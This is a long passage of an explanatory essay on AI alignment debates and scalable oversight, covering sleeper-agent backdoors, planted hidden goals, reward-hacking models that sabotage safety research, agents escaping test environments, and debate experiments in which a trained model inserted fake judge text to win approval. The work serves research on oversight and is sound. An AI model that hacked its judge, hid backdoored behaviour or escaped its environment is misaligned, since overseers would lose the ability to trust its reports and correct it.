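The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that humans leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, because evolution could pass on only genes. Culture removed that obstacle, and human abilities rose sharply without a matching change in genes. Developers already train AI directly on what people have learned, so AI can't make the same leap by removing that obstacle. If Pope is right, the example gives little reason to expect a sudden turn, though it still shows that a process can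 produce goals that differ from what it selects for.

Experiments on current models offer some evidence for both sides. Ouyang and colleagues found that some good behaviour extended to new cases. Their models followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in the training data. In a study that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested o3 on cases where what people wanted conflicted with what the grading program would reward. As training went on, o3 increasingly chose what the grader would reward. This is the case Soares worries about, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour during ordinary training and the model turns out to have learned the wrong one.

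Rogero also reports an Anthropic study in which models that had learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats, but not from more complex tasks. Anyone who tested the models only in chat would have thought RLHF had fixed them. None of these experiments involved a sudden rise in capability, so they are evidence about whether alignment can lag behind capability, but not about whether it will do so all at once.

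### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares combine these arguments in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into the time before an AI is able to kill or escape from everyone and the time after. Developers can test and repair the AI before that point, but their fixes have to work after it. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for as long as they like but can't reach once it has left. NASA lost its Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982, after six years of operation, when a command meant to help the batteries overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna. Engineers knew how to fix the mistake but could no longer send the lander a message.

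Several reviewers thought the division too sharp. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill both objected that the argument depends on a sudden leap in capability, which the book doesn't support well enough. If change is gradual, the last system before the line and the first one after it will be much alike, and people will have studied a long series of similar systems. Some system might also try to escape while it was still too weak to succeed, which would warn people.

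Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument does not depend on a sudden leap in capability. However smoothly capability grows, he argued, there must be a first system that could succeed, and nobody will have tested their methods on one. He is right that there will be a first such system, but gradual progress reduces how far developers have to extrapolate from the systems they have tested. That matters a great deal in deciding whether practice on weaker systems is worthwhile.

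The two Fable models, 5.1 and 5.2, are a small example of how much can change between successive versions. A sentence that hardly affected one cut the other's cheating by about four-fifths. General benchmark scores can therefore rise gradually while the one trait that determines whether tests are informative changes fairly abruptly. The agents that got out of OpenAI's test environments in 2026 gave the kind of warning that reviewers hoped to get from failed escapes. But a system that could estimate its own chances of escaping might wait until they were good.

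In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the researcher John Wentworth agrees with people like LeCun that things will probably turn out well if developers can see problems and fix them one after another. He concludes that this process has broken down in most futures where AI kills everyone. It would break down if capability jumped suddenly, or if a system behaved well until it could take over.

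It can also break down without a jump or deception, because people don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines somebody who asks a powerful AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works but is easy to turn into a bomb. The user never thought to ask about that, and the AI only answered the question. Repair can even make such faults harder to find. If a model has 100 faults and its developers can see only 50, fixing those leaves 50 faults and none that the developers know about.

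Wentworth's argument can hold even if repair will probably work. Suppose the chance that it works is 80%. Companies will work on ordinary, visible faults anyway because they want working products, so extra research makes the most difference in the other 20% of cases. LeCun could therefore be right about what will probably happen and still be wrong about where researchers should spend their time. But research for those cases gets little feedback, since by assumption the usual signs of success are unreliable there.

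### Building the fault on purpose

If a fault might not appear on its own until it is dangerous, researchers can put it into a weak model now and practise dealing with it there. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies a model deliberately given access to the program that marks its work, describes such set-ups as a common method in alignment research.

The best-known case is Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment of January 2024. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted after standard safety training, including RLHF. Training against examples of the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a simple test of the network's internal activity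 could predict almost perfectly when one of these models was about to misbehave.

In 2025 the company used the method to test the people who do the testing. One team gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting the known biases of reward models, and four other teams tried to find out what the goal was. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data.

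This directly answers part of Yudkowsky's argument. Developers do not have to wait for deception to arise in a system that can defeat them, and they can measure how often their methods catch it. A planted fault lets them estimate *q* in the formula above. But the estimate may be too high, because a habit that researchers add in a few hours of extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops over the whole of a model's training, as Anthropic cautioned about its internal test. The Anthropic models that learned to reward hack are closer to the natural case, because their sabotage was a side effect that nobody had trained for. Still, all these models were too weak to escape, so experiments on them could not test what happens when a system has a real chance of defeating its developers.

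That last limit applies equally to both sides of the dispute with LeCun. It counts against the incremental view because years of repairing weaker systems may not prepare anyone for the first one that can resist repair. It also counts against early experiments that use a weak model in place of a human overseer, because the stronger model isn't trying to defeat its supervisor. Yudkowsky and Soares accept both conclusions and want an international ban on building superhuman AI.

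People who don't go that far can still use the argument to choose experiments. An oversight method that fails on a model that isn't resisting is unlikely to work on one that is, so the failure probably carries over. A success carries over only if the conditions that produced it still hold. RLHF worked on both Atari games and chatbots because people could tell good behaviour from bad. To learn how long an oversight method will keep working, researchers have to find out what happens when people can't tell the difference.

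## How could a weaker overseer judge a stronger system?

RLHF relies on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, even if they couldn't produce the good one themselves. Early work on overseeing superhuman systems relies on this difference. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it.

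Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once can take a computer a very long time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip by ticking off the cities. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have this gap, although nobody has proved it.

If the computer reports that no such trip exists, the person checking has no trip to inspect. Safety claims often deny that something exists in the same way. Checking the claim that a program has no security hole, for example, may mean searching the whole program. Checking a bare yes or no can also be as hard as working out the answer, so Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation too. Other outcomes are too technical for most people to judge, such as machine code, or appear too late, such as the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem.

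A person checking a stronger system's work may recognise a security hole they could never have found themselves if another system points to it. They may also be able to judge a small piece of a program when they can't judge the whole.

### Testing oversight without a superhuman system

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study how to oversee a superhuman system before researchers have one. LeCun's complaint that there is nothing to study assumes that they must wait. For Cotra's approach, the model only has to be better at some task than the people overseeing it, and researchers can arrange that by choosing the people. In *sandwiching*, they pick a task on which the model is more capable than its overseers but less capable than experts. The overseers try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts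 then check the results.

One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor could read, along with discredited studies and bad advice from social media. The test is whether people with no medical training can get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. Doctors then check the advice, and if they find mistakes, the researchers change the method and try again. The researchers want a method that works the first time, because experts won't be able to check the work of a system that outperforms them all.

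Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic, with answer keys in place of experts. Ten people, five per task, each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, which they could ask anything, and another 100 without it. One task used exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other gave people five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

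| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone | 57% | 59% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People using the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Combined answers of four people using the chatbot | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

People learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic, to ask about each option in a fresh conversation, and to ask for quotations they could find in the story. Even so, when the combined answer carried the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories. The researchers also showed people the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do with a superhuman system, and left out one person from each group who had beaten the chatbot without any help.

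Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. People were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had more than one exchange with the chatbot. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will get about 57% right. If the same person copies the chatbot instead of guessing, and the chatbot is right 57% of the time on those questions, the score becomes

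0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%

That matches the result for the exam questions, and it requires no skill at judging the chatbot. The same calculation for the stories gives about 72%, five points below the actual score, so asking for quotations may have helped with the stories.

Copying stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. Recchia and colleagues ran two further studies with GPT-4, the first using questions meant to be hard for non-specialists. The simple methods they tested gave no overall advantage. Reading arguments for both answers did help people on questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, but people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were false. These findings are disappointing, but researchers could obtain them with an ordinary model and an answer key, which counts against LeCun's complaint.

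### Splitting a judgement into parts

Some questions are too large for one person to judge even with a helpful chatbot. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transport system. A quick opinion may be badly wrong, and the real results take about ten years to arrive. Their method, *iterated amplification*, trains a model on such questions in repeated passes. One pass goes like this:

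1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost, which passengers it would serve badly and what could go wrong.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines the answers into a judgement, deciding for example how much a shorter journey is worth.
4. Developers train the model to give that judgement directly when somebody asks the original question.

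The model then does alone what previously took a person working with several copies of it, and the next round starts with copies of this better model. The model can learn from the group as long as the group does at least slightly better than a single copy. To save human time, developers also train a second network to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and that network generates the training examples.

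Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. One was to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated dozens of times. To find the item's place after 16 shuffles, the model could find its place after eight, then work out where eight more would move it. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a short program split the questions in place of a person, so although the experiment showed that the training works, it didn't show that people can split real questions this way.

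*Recursive reward modelling*, from Leike and colleagues, uses AI help to judge work rather than to answer questions. Suppose developers want to train a model to write a fantasy novel, but nobody has time to read every draft. They first use ordinary human feedback to train assistants for simpler jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. A person reads the assistants' reports and rates the novel. Developers use those ratings to train a reward model, which they then use to train the novel-writing model, as in RLHF. The finished model can then help them judge something harder.

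Together, the assistants have to check everything that matters. If nobody asks whether the plot makes sense, training may push it in any direction that raises the other ratings. Wentworth's imagined user made a similar mistake by not asking whether the fusion generator could become a bomb. Leike and colleagues suggest having one assistant propose the list of checks and another look for omissions. They leave open whether an assistant's small errors would cause larger ones in the model it helps to train. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that people may need ways to inspect the models' internal workings, in case a model behaves deceptively.

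### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. Developers train both systems to win, so each has a reason to raise whatever the judge forgot to ask about. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may not hold in every setting.

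Suppose a judge wants to know the total of 1,048,576 numbers but has time to look at only one of them. One system, the claimant, says that the total is 5,000,007, when it is really 5,000,000. The claimant also has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to 5,000,007. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong. The other system, the challenger, has added up both halves itself and names a wrong one. The claimant then splits that half in two and gives a subtotal for each part, and they continue in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number is left, because

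1,048,576 ÷ 2²⁰ = 1

By now the claimant has committed to this number being 12. The judge looks at the list, sees a 5 and declares the challenger the winner. The claimant could have spread its error of 7 over several parts of the list, but at least one part would still have been wrong at every split. An honest claimant would have won, because every subtotal would have been right and the challenger could only have led the judge to a number that matched the list. The judge did 20 additions and looked up one number. A list of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds.

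Debate could also help with the million lines of code that no reviewer can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a challenger says that one function in a large program gives a wrong result for a certain input. A second debater responds by tracing the function step by step. The challenger disputes one step, which calls on a library of shared code, and the second debater cites the library's documentation. The challenger replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

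Irving and colleagues also worked out how much a weak judge could settle in principle. They modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. This is the usual mathematical stand-in for a feasible amount of work. What the judge can settle depends on how much help it gets:

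- Alone, it can answer the questions in the class P, which are those that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- With one system proposing answers, it can settle the questions in NP. Whenever the answer to one of these is yes, there is a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time, as with the round trip.
- With two systems debating as well as possible, it can settle every question in PSPACE. A computer can answer these with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes. They include finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

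The result for debate follows from the structure of an argument. Let *q* be the question and *H* the judge's verdict after statements x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The claimant can be sure of winning if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The claimant has a winning strategy if it can make an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever the challenger replies, the claimant has a further statement x₃, and so on, until the judge rules in its favour. A winning strategy in chess has the same form. Theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can take this form, with a suitable judge and a polynomial number of statements, so perfect debaters would settle any such question. They would need to show the judge only the one line of argument on which they disagree, not every possible argument.

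The theorem holds for perfect debaters of any design, so it is an exception to LeCun's premise that safety measures depend on how a system works. But whether training produces anything close to perfect debaters may well depend on their design, and Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy.

Human judges are also less reliable than algorithms. They may reject a true argument because they dislike its conclusion, or lose track of a debate with 100 statements. They may also find it hard to weigh many pieces of weak evidence when the debate covers only one of them. They need some fact that neither side can fake, since a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Experiments have had mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the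 judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

### When neither side can find the error

The challenger won the debate about the total because it could add up each half. If it had to guess each time which half was wrong, and only one number was wrong, it would have found that number in only about one in 1,048,576 debates. In 2020 Beth Barnes, who had been testing debate with people, described arguments that put an honest debater in this position. An *obfuscated argument* contains an error that neither side can locate, even if both know it is there. People arguing for wrong answers to physics problems could often construct one.

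Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose the claimant says that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are, so both systems know the claim is false. The claimant splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into four ranges and makes a separate claim that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these four claims is false. To identify the false one in every round, the challenger would have to find the factor, which no published method can do in a reasonable time for a number this large.

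The judge can't side with a challenger just for saying there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say that about any long, correct argument. Irving and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem only by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. With real systems, a dishonest claimant can use a strategy that needs little computation but that an honest challenger doesn't have enough computing power to refute.

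Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras first got round this in 2023 by making debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person could judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument may be too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own reasoning is short. For example, a system that wrote a program would have to document every part of it fully enough to answer every plausible objection in advance.

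In their 2025 method, *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent no longer has to find the error. One system, the *prover*, splits its claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, only says how likely each part is to be true. The prover picks a part and says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right. Leaving out a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward for the round is

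a × (z − p)

where *p* is the estimate and *a* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round a person judges the part, and *z* is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. In earlier rounds the prover splits the part again, and a random draw based on the estimator's new estimates determines *z*. The prover can therefore profit when the estimates contradict each other. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

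In the debate about the prime number, the estimator can assign the whole claim a 0% chance of being true and each of the four statements a 75% chance. These estimates are consistent because exactly one statement is false. If the prover picks a statement at random and challenges its 75% estimate as too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so it gains nothing on average. It can do better only if it has some information about where the factor is. The prover also loses the starting reward it would have earned if the estimator had agreed with its claim.

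An honest prover can still win if the estimator unfairly doubts a sound argument. The prover keeps choosing the part with the worst estimate until the estimator contradicts itself or a person corrects the last estimate. Later rounds count for more, so what the prover gains at the end outweighs anything it lost earlier.

For this to work, the prover must be able to answer every part of its own argument correctly. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100.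 For the mathematical parts of an argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for a proof in Lean, which a computer can check.

If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the method rejects it, which makes the method less useful but gives a dishonest prover no advantage. Three new co-authors found a mistake in how the 2025 version defined stability, and the team published a corrected theorem in July 2026.

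Some practical obstacles remain. The computation the estimator needs grows with 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of parts in each split, a factor of 4,096 for four parts and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it constructs one using the correct answers, which nobody would have. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training found one. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get any particular question wrong.

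### Which guarantees hold as the gap widens?

In both theorems, the judge can be far weaker than the debaters, but the two debaters can't differ too much in ability. A claimant much stronger than its challenger could tell lies the challenger can't refute, which is why Irving and colleagues suggest having a model debate a copy of itself. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the theorem limits how much more. Neither requirement gets harder to meet just because the gap in ability between AI systems and people grows.

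Both theorems assume that the judge answers the last, small question correctly. A more capable debater might be better at steering the debate towards questions that people reliably get wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human errors as a problem for later work. So the gap between people and AI could still matter because of the judge's mistakes, rather than the length or difficulty of the argument.

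Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling have no comparable theorem. Both require each model to be good enough to help with the next stage, so they depend on keeping the gap between overseer and system small at every step. A sandwiching experiment provides direct evidence only about the gap the researchers tested.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a guarantee that does not require overseers to match the system's ability. An agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score all of them, and the method subtracts a penalty from any action whose scores differ from the default's. After each action, it changes the weight of the penalty, λ, according to

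λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. In the long run the rate of harm can't stay above α, provided that the default action is safe and a high enough penalty makes the agent choose it. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger agent with deliberately bad aims close to the target rate.

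This guarantee depends on somebody noticing the harm. A rule like this one would keep relaxing the penalty until somebody reported a breach like that of Australia's Medicare portal. The guarantee also limits only how often harm occurs, and an irreversible disaster would count as a single harmful action.

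## Do debate and critique help weak judges in experiments?

The theorems about debate can't show how often real judges get the last, small question right. To find out, researchers test debate on questions whose answers they already know and count how often judges choose correctly.

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. This imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who believed the consultant every time would be right only half the time, so consultancy is easy for debate to beat, easier than a judge who answers without help.

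### When the judge can't read the text

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not help human judges answer questions about a long text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that debate did help judges when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got clear gains with AI debaters. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from it. People who judged these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. AI judges were right 76% of the time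 with debate and 48% with only the question. With consultancy, people were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%.

The researchers also made the AI speakers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one most likely to win over the judge. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Part of this contrast arose because the AI judge was gullible. Julian Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that it had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) repeated the test with a better-calibrated judge and debaters they had trained to win, and found that this training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

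The judges in these experiments could have understood the document but weren't shown it, so two well-informed debaters could help by quoting the right passage. By contrast, a reviewer faced with a million lines of code can see all the evidence but can't follow it. Showing the judge the hidden text is also simpler than holding a debate. When Khan and colleagues let the AI judge read the story, it scored about 92%, compared with 76% with debate.

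*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. On most tasks, the judges could see all the material. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge, but otherwise made little or no difference.

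In another test, the AI chose which answer to defend, as it would in real use. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally well whether its answer was right or wrong. When a second AI argued against the choice, the judge became much better at rejecting wrong answers and only slightly worse at accepting right ones. In training, a judge who approves whatever the model already believes will reinforce its mistakes.

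### When a critic helps

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps and when it doesn't. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution with no critic present. The proposer never had to argue for an answer it hadn't given, so this was a fairer comparison than the usual one.

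They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", it takes

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and then averages the two results. Suppose the proposer is right 61% of the time and the judge approves everything. The judge's accuracy is 61%, which looks respectable, but it never catches a wrong answer. Its F1 is about 0.76 for "right" and zero for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

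| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked the solution itself: without critic, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14 points (7 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 16 points | 100%, 100% |
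| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | None | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | None | 67%, 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict.

The size of the gap between debater and judge does not explain the results. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap on the same kind of task, but debate helped only the Qwen pair. Leike and colleagues built their approach on the assumption that checking is easier than solving, but this was not enough to make debate work. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs where debate failed.

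In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better than the judges, and the judges checked less after seeing a critique, often just summarising its argument. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they present these conditions for a gain as a hypothesis.

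Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for right ones hardly changed. If developers used these verdicts in training, they would reward fewer wrong solutions and about as many right ones.

Further argument added little. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, it gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. These results show that a second opinion helps, but provide little evidence that the long exchanges on which the theorem by Irving and colleagues relies do too. They fit earlier studies, which Elasky and colleagues cite, in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented some problems.

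Michael objected in a comment that a critic who is free to agree isn't really debating, and that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal replied in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairs.

The same post adds results for mathematics, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. In one of those two, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw the solution without any arguments. The critic had therefore only undone the harm done by one-sided persuasion. The large gains on code and logic hold up better when debate is compared with showing the judge the solution alone. The Gemini judge, for example, scored 0.91 with debate and 0.72 with the solution alone.

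Even successful judges relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge classified about 88% of cases correctly when its critic was right and 47% when its critic was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping". If so, the judge has to trust the critic instead of the proposer. The critics in this experiment were not rewarded in training for misleading anyone.

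### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI models on the same material in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Across several versions of the experiment, 507 people took part. In the basic version, each person chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the broader topic.

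Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Among people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though they became more confident.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the first figure was below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, so the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points. This group alone therefore doesn't clearly show that people did better than chance after a debate. Another group read debates before discussing them with others, and when Carro and colleagues pooled the two groups, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%. That is stronger evidence that debate helped, but judges who are wrong nearly four times in ten would still give poor training signals.

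Voting helped more. When the researchers combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident people raised the figure to 65.3%. A small gain from voting is what one would expect from judges who make independent mistakes. If each of three judges has a 57.6% chance of being right, the chance that at least two are right is

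0.576³ + 3 × 0.576² × 0.424 ≈ 61%

Discussion, by contrast, left people's accuracy almost unchanged.

AI judges gave much less consistent results:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

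Among the AI models in the table, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title is too sweeping, since one AI judge did correct itself. Most of the other AI judges already knew many of the facts, so they had less room to improve and finished far more accurate than the people.

To remove that advantage, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Accuracy then rose from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4. The judges had to follow instructions both to keep a belief and to revise it if the arguments were good enough, so it is hard to say how much of the result reflects their judgement.

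In panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion about 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it about 18% of the time. Using seven copies instead of three did not significantly help. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes lack the independence that voting depends on.

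Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The people in their experiment had probably never read about mirror life, whereas the AI models had. If that explains the contrast, the human result is closer to the experiments with hidden stories than to oversight of a system whose reasoning people can't follow.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests why questioning a single AI helped people so little. It found that AI models persuaded people who had little initial confidence of false claims as easily as true ones. True claims had an advantage only with people who already felt sure of the truth. That advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones, and it may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

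### Training debaters to win

In the experiments by Elasky and Carro, the debaters followed written instructions. Training debaters to win, as Irving and colleagues proposed, puts much more pressure on the judge because it reinforces whatever tactics win.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which puts an AI judge in the place of human raters. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, as follows:

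1. One copy of the model, the generator, writes a solution.
2. Another copy, the critic, argues against it within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If a share *r* of the votes goes to the generator, it earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*. Both rewards train the same model, while the judge stays fixed.

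For comparison, they trained one model with the same judge but no critic, and another on the correct answers. At its best point, the model trained without a critic solved 72.6% of new problems. The model trained through debate reached 74.7% and the one trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The difference of two percentage points rests on only three training runs without a critic and four with one. More importantly, after the peak, the model's accuracy fell without a critic even as the judge's approval kept rising, while accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. Developers who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so they need a method that keeps accuracy from falling much if they train too long.

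The model trained without a critic had learned to insert text made to look as if it came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text, and by 60%, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Bengio had warned LeCun of a similar problem with a judge that has stopped learning. The judge doesn't learn in debate either, but the critic does, and can point out a trick the judge would have missed.

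Another result suggests why tricks like these persist. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, but the model trained by the judge lost less of its ability to win the judge's approval. They suggest that a weakness in the judge is the same for every question, whereas the mathematical skills needed vary. A model may therefore need little training data to learn a trick that works on every question.

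The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of such training unless developers restrict the players. Their word limits worked, but also stopped critics from explaining subtle errors fully.

Instructions had little lasting effect on either player. The researchers told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely confirmed them, because doing so earned nothing. In another test, they told the generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode that instruction too, since right answers won more votes. Prompting a model to misbehave is a mild test, though, because training might not override a model's own lasting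 aim so easily.

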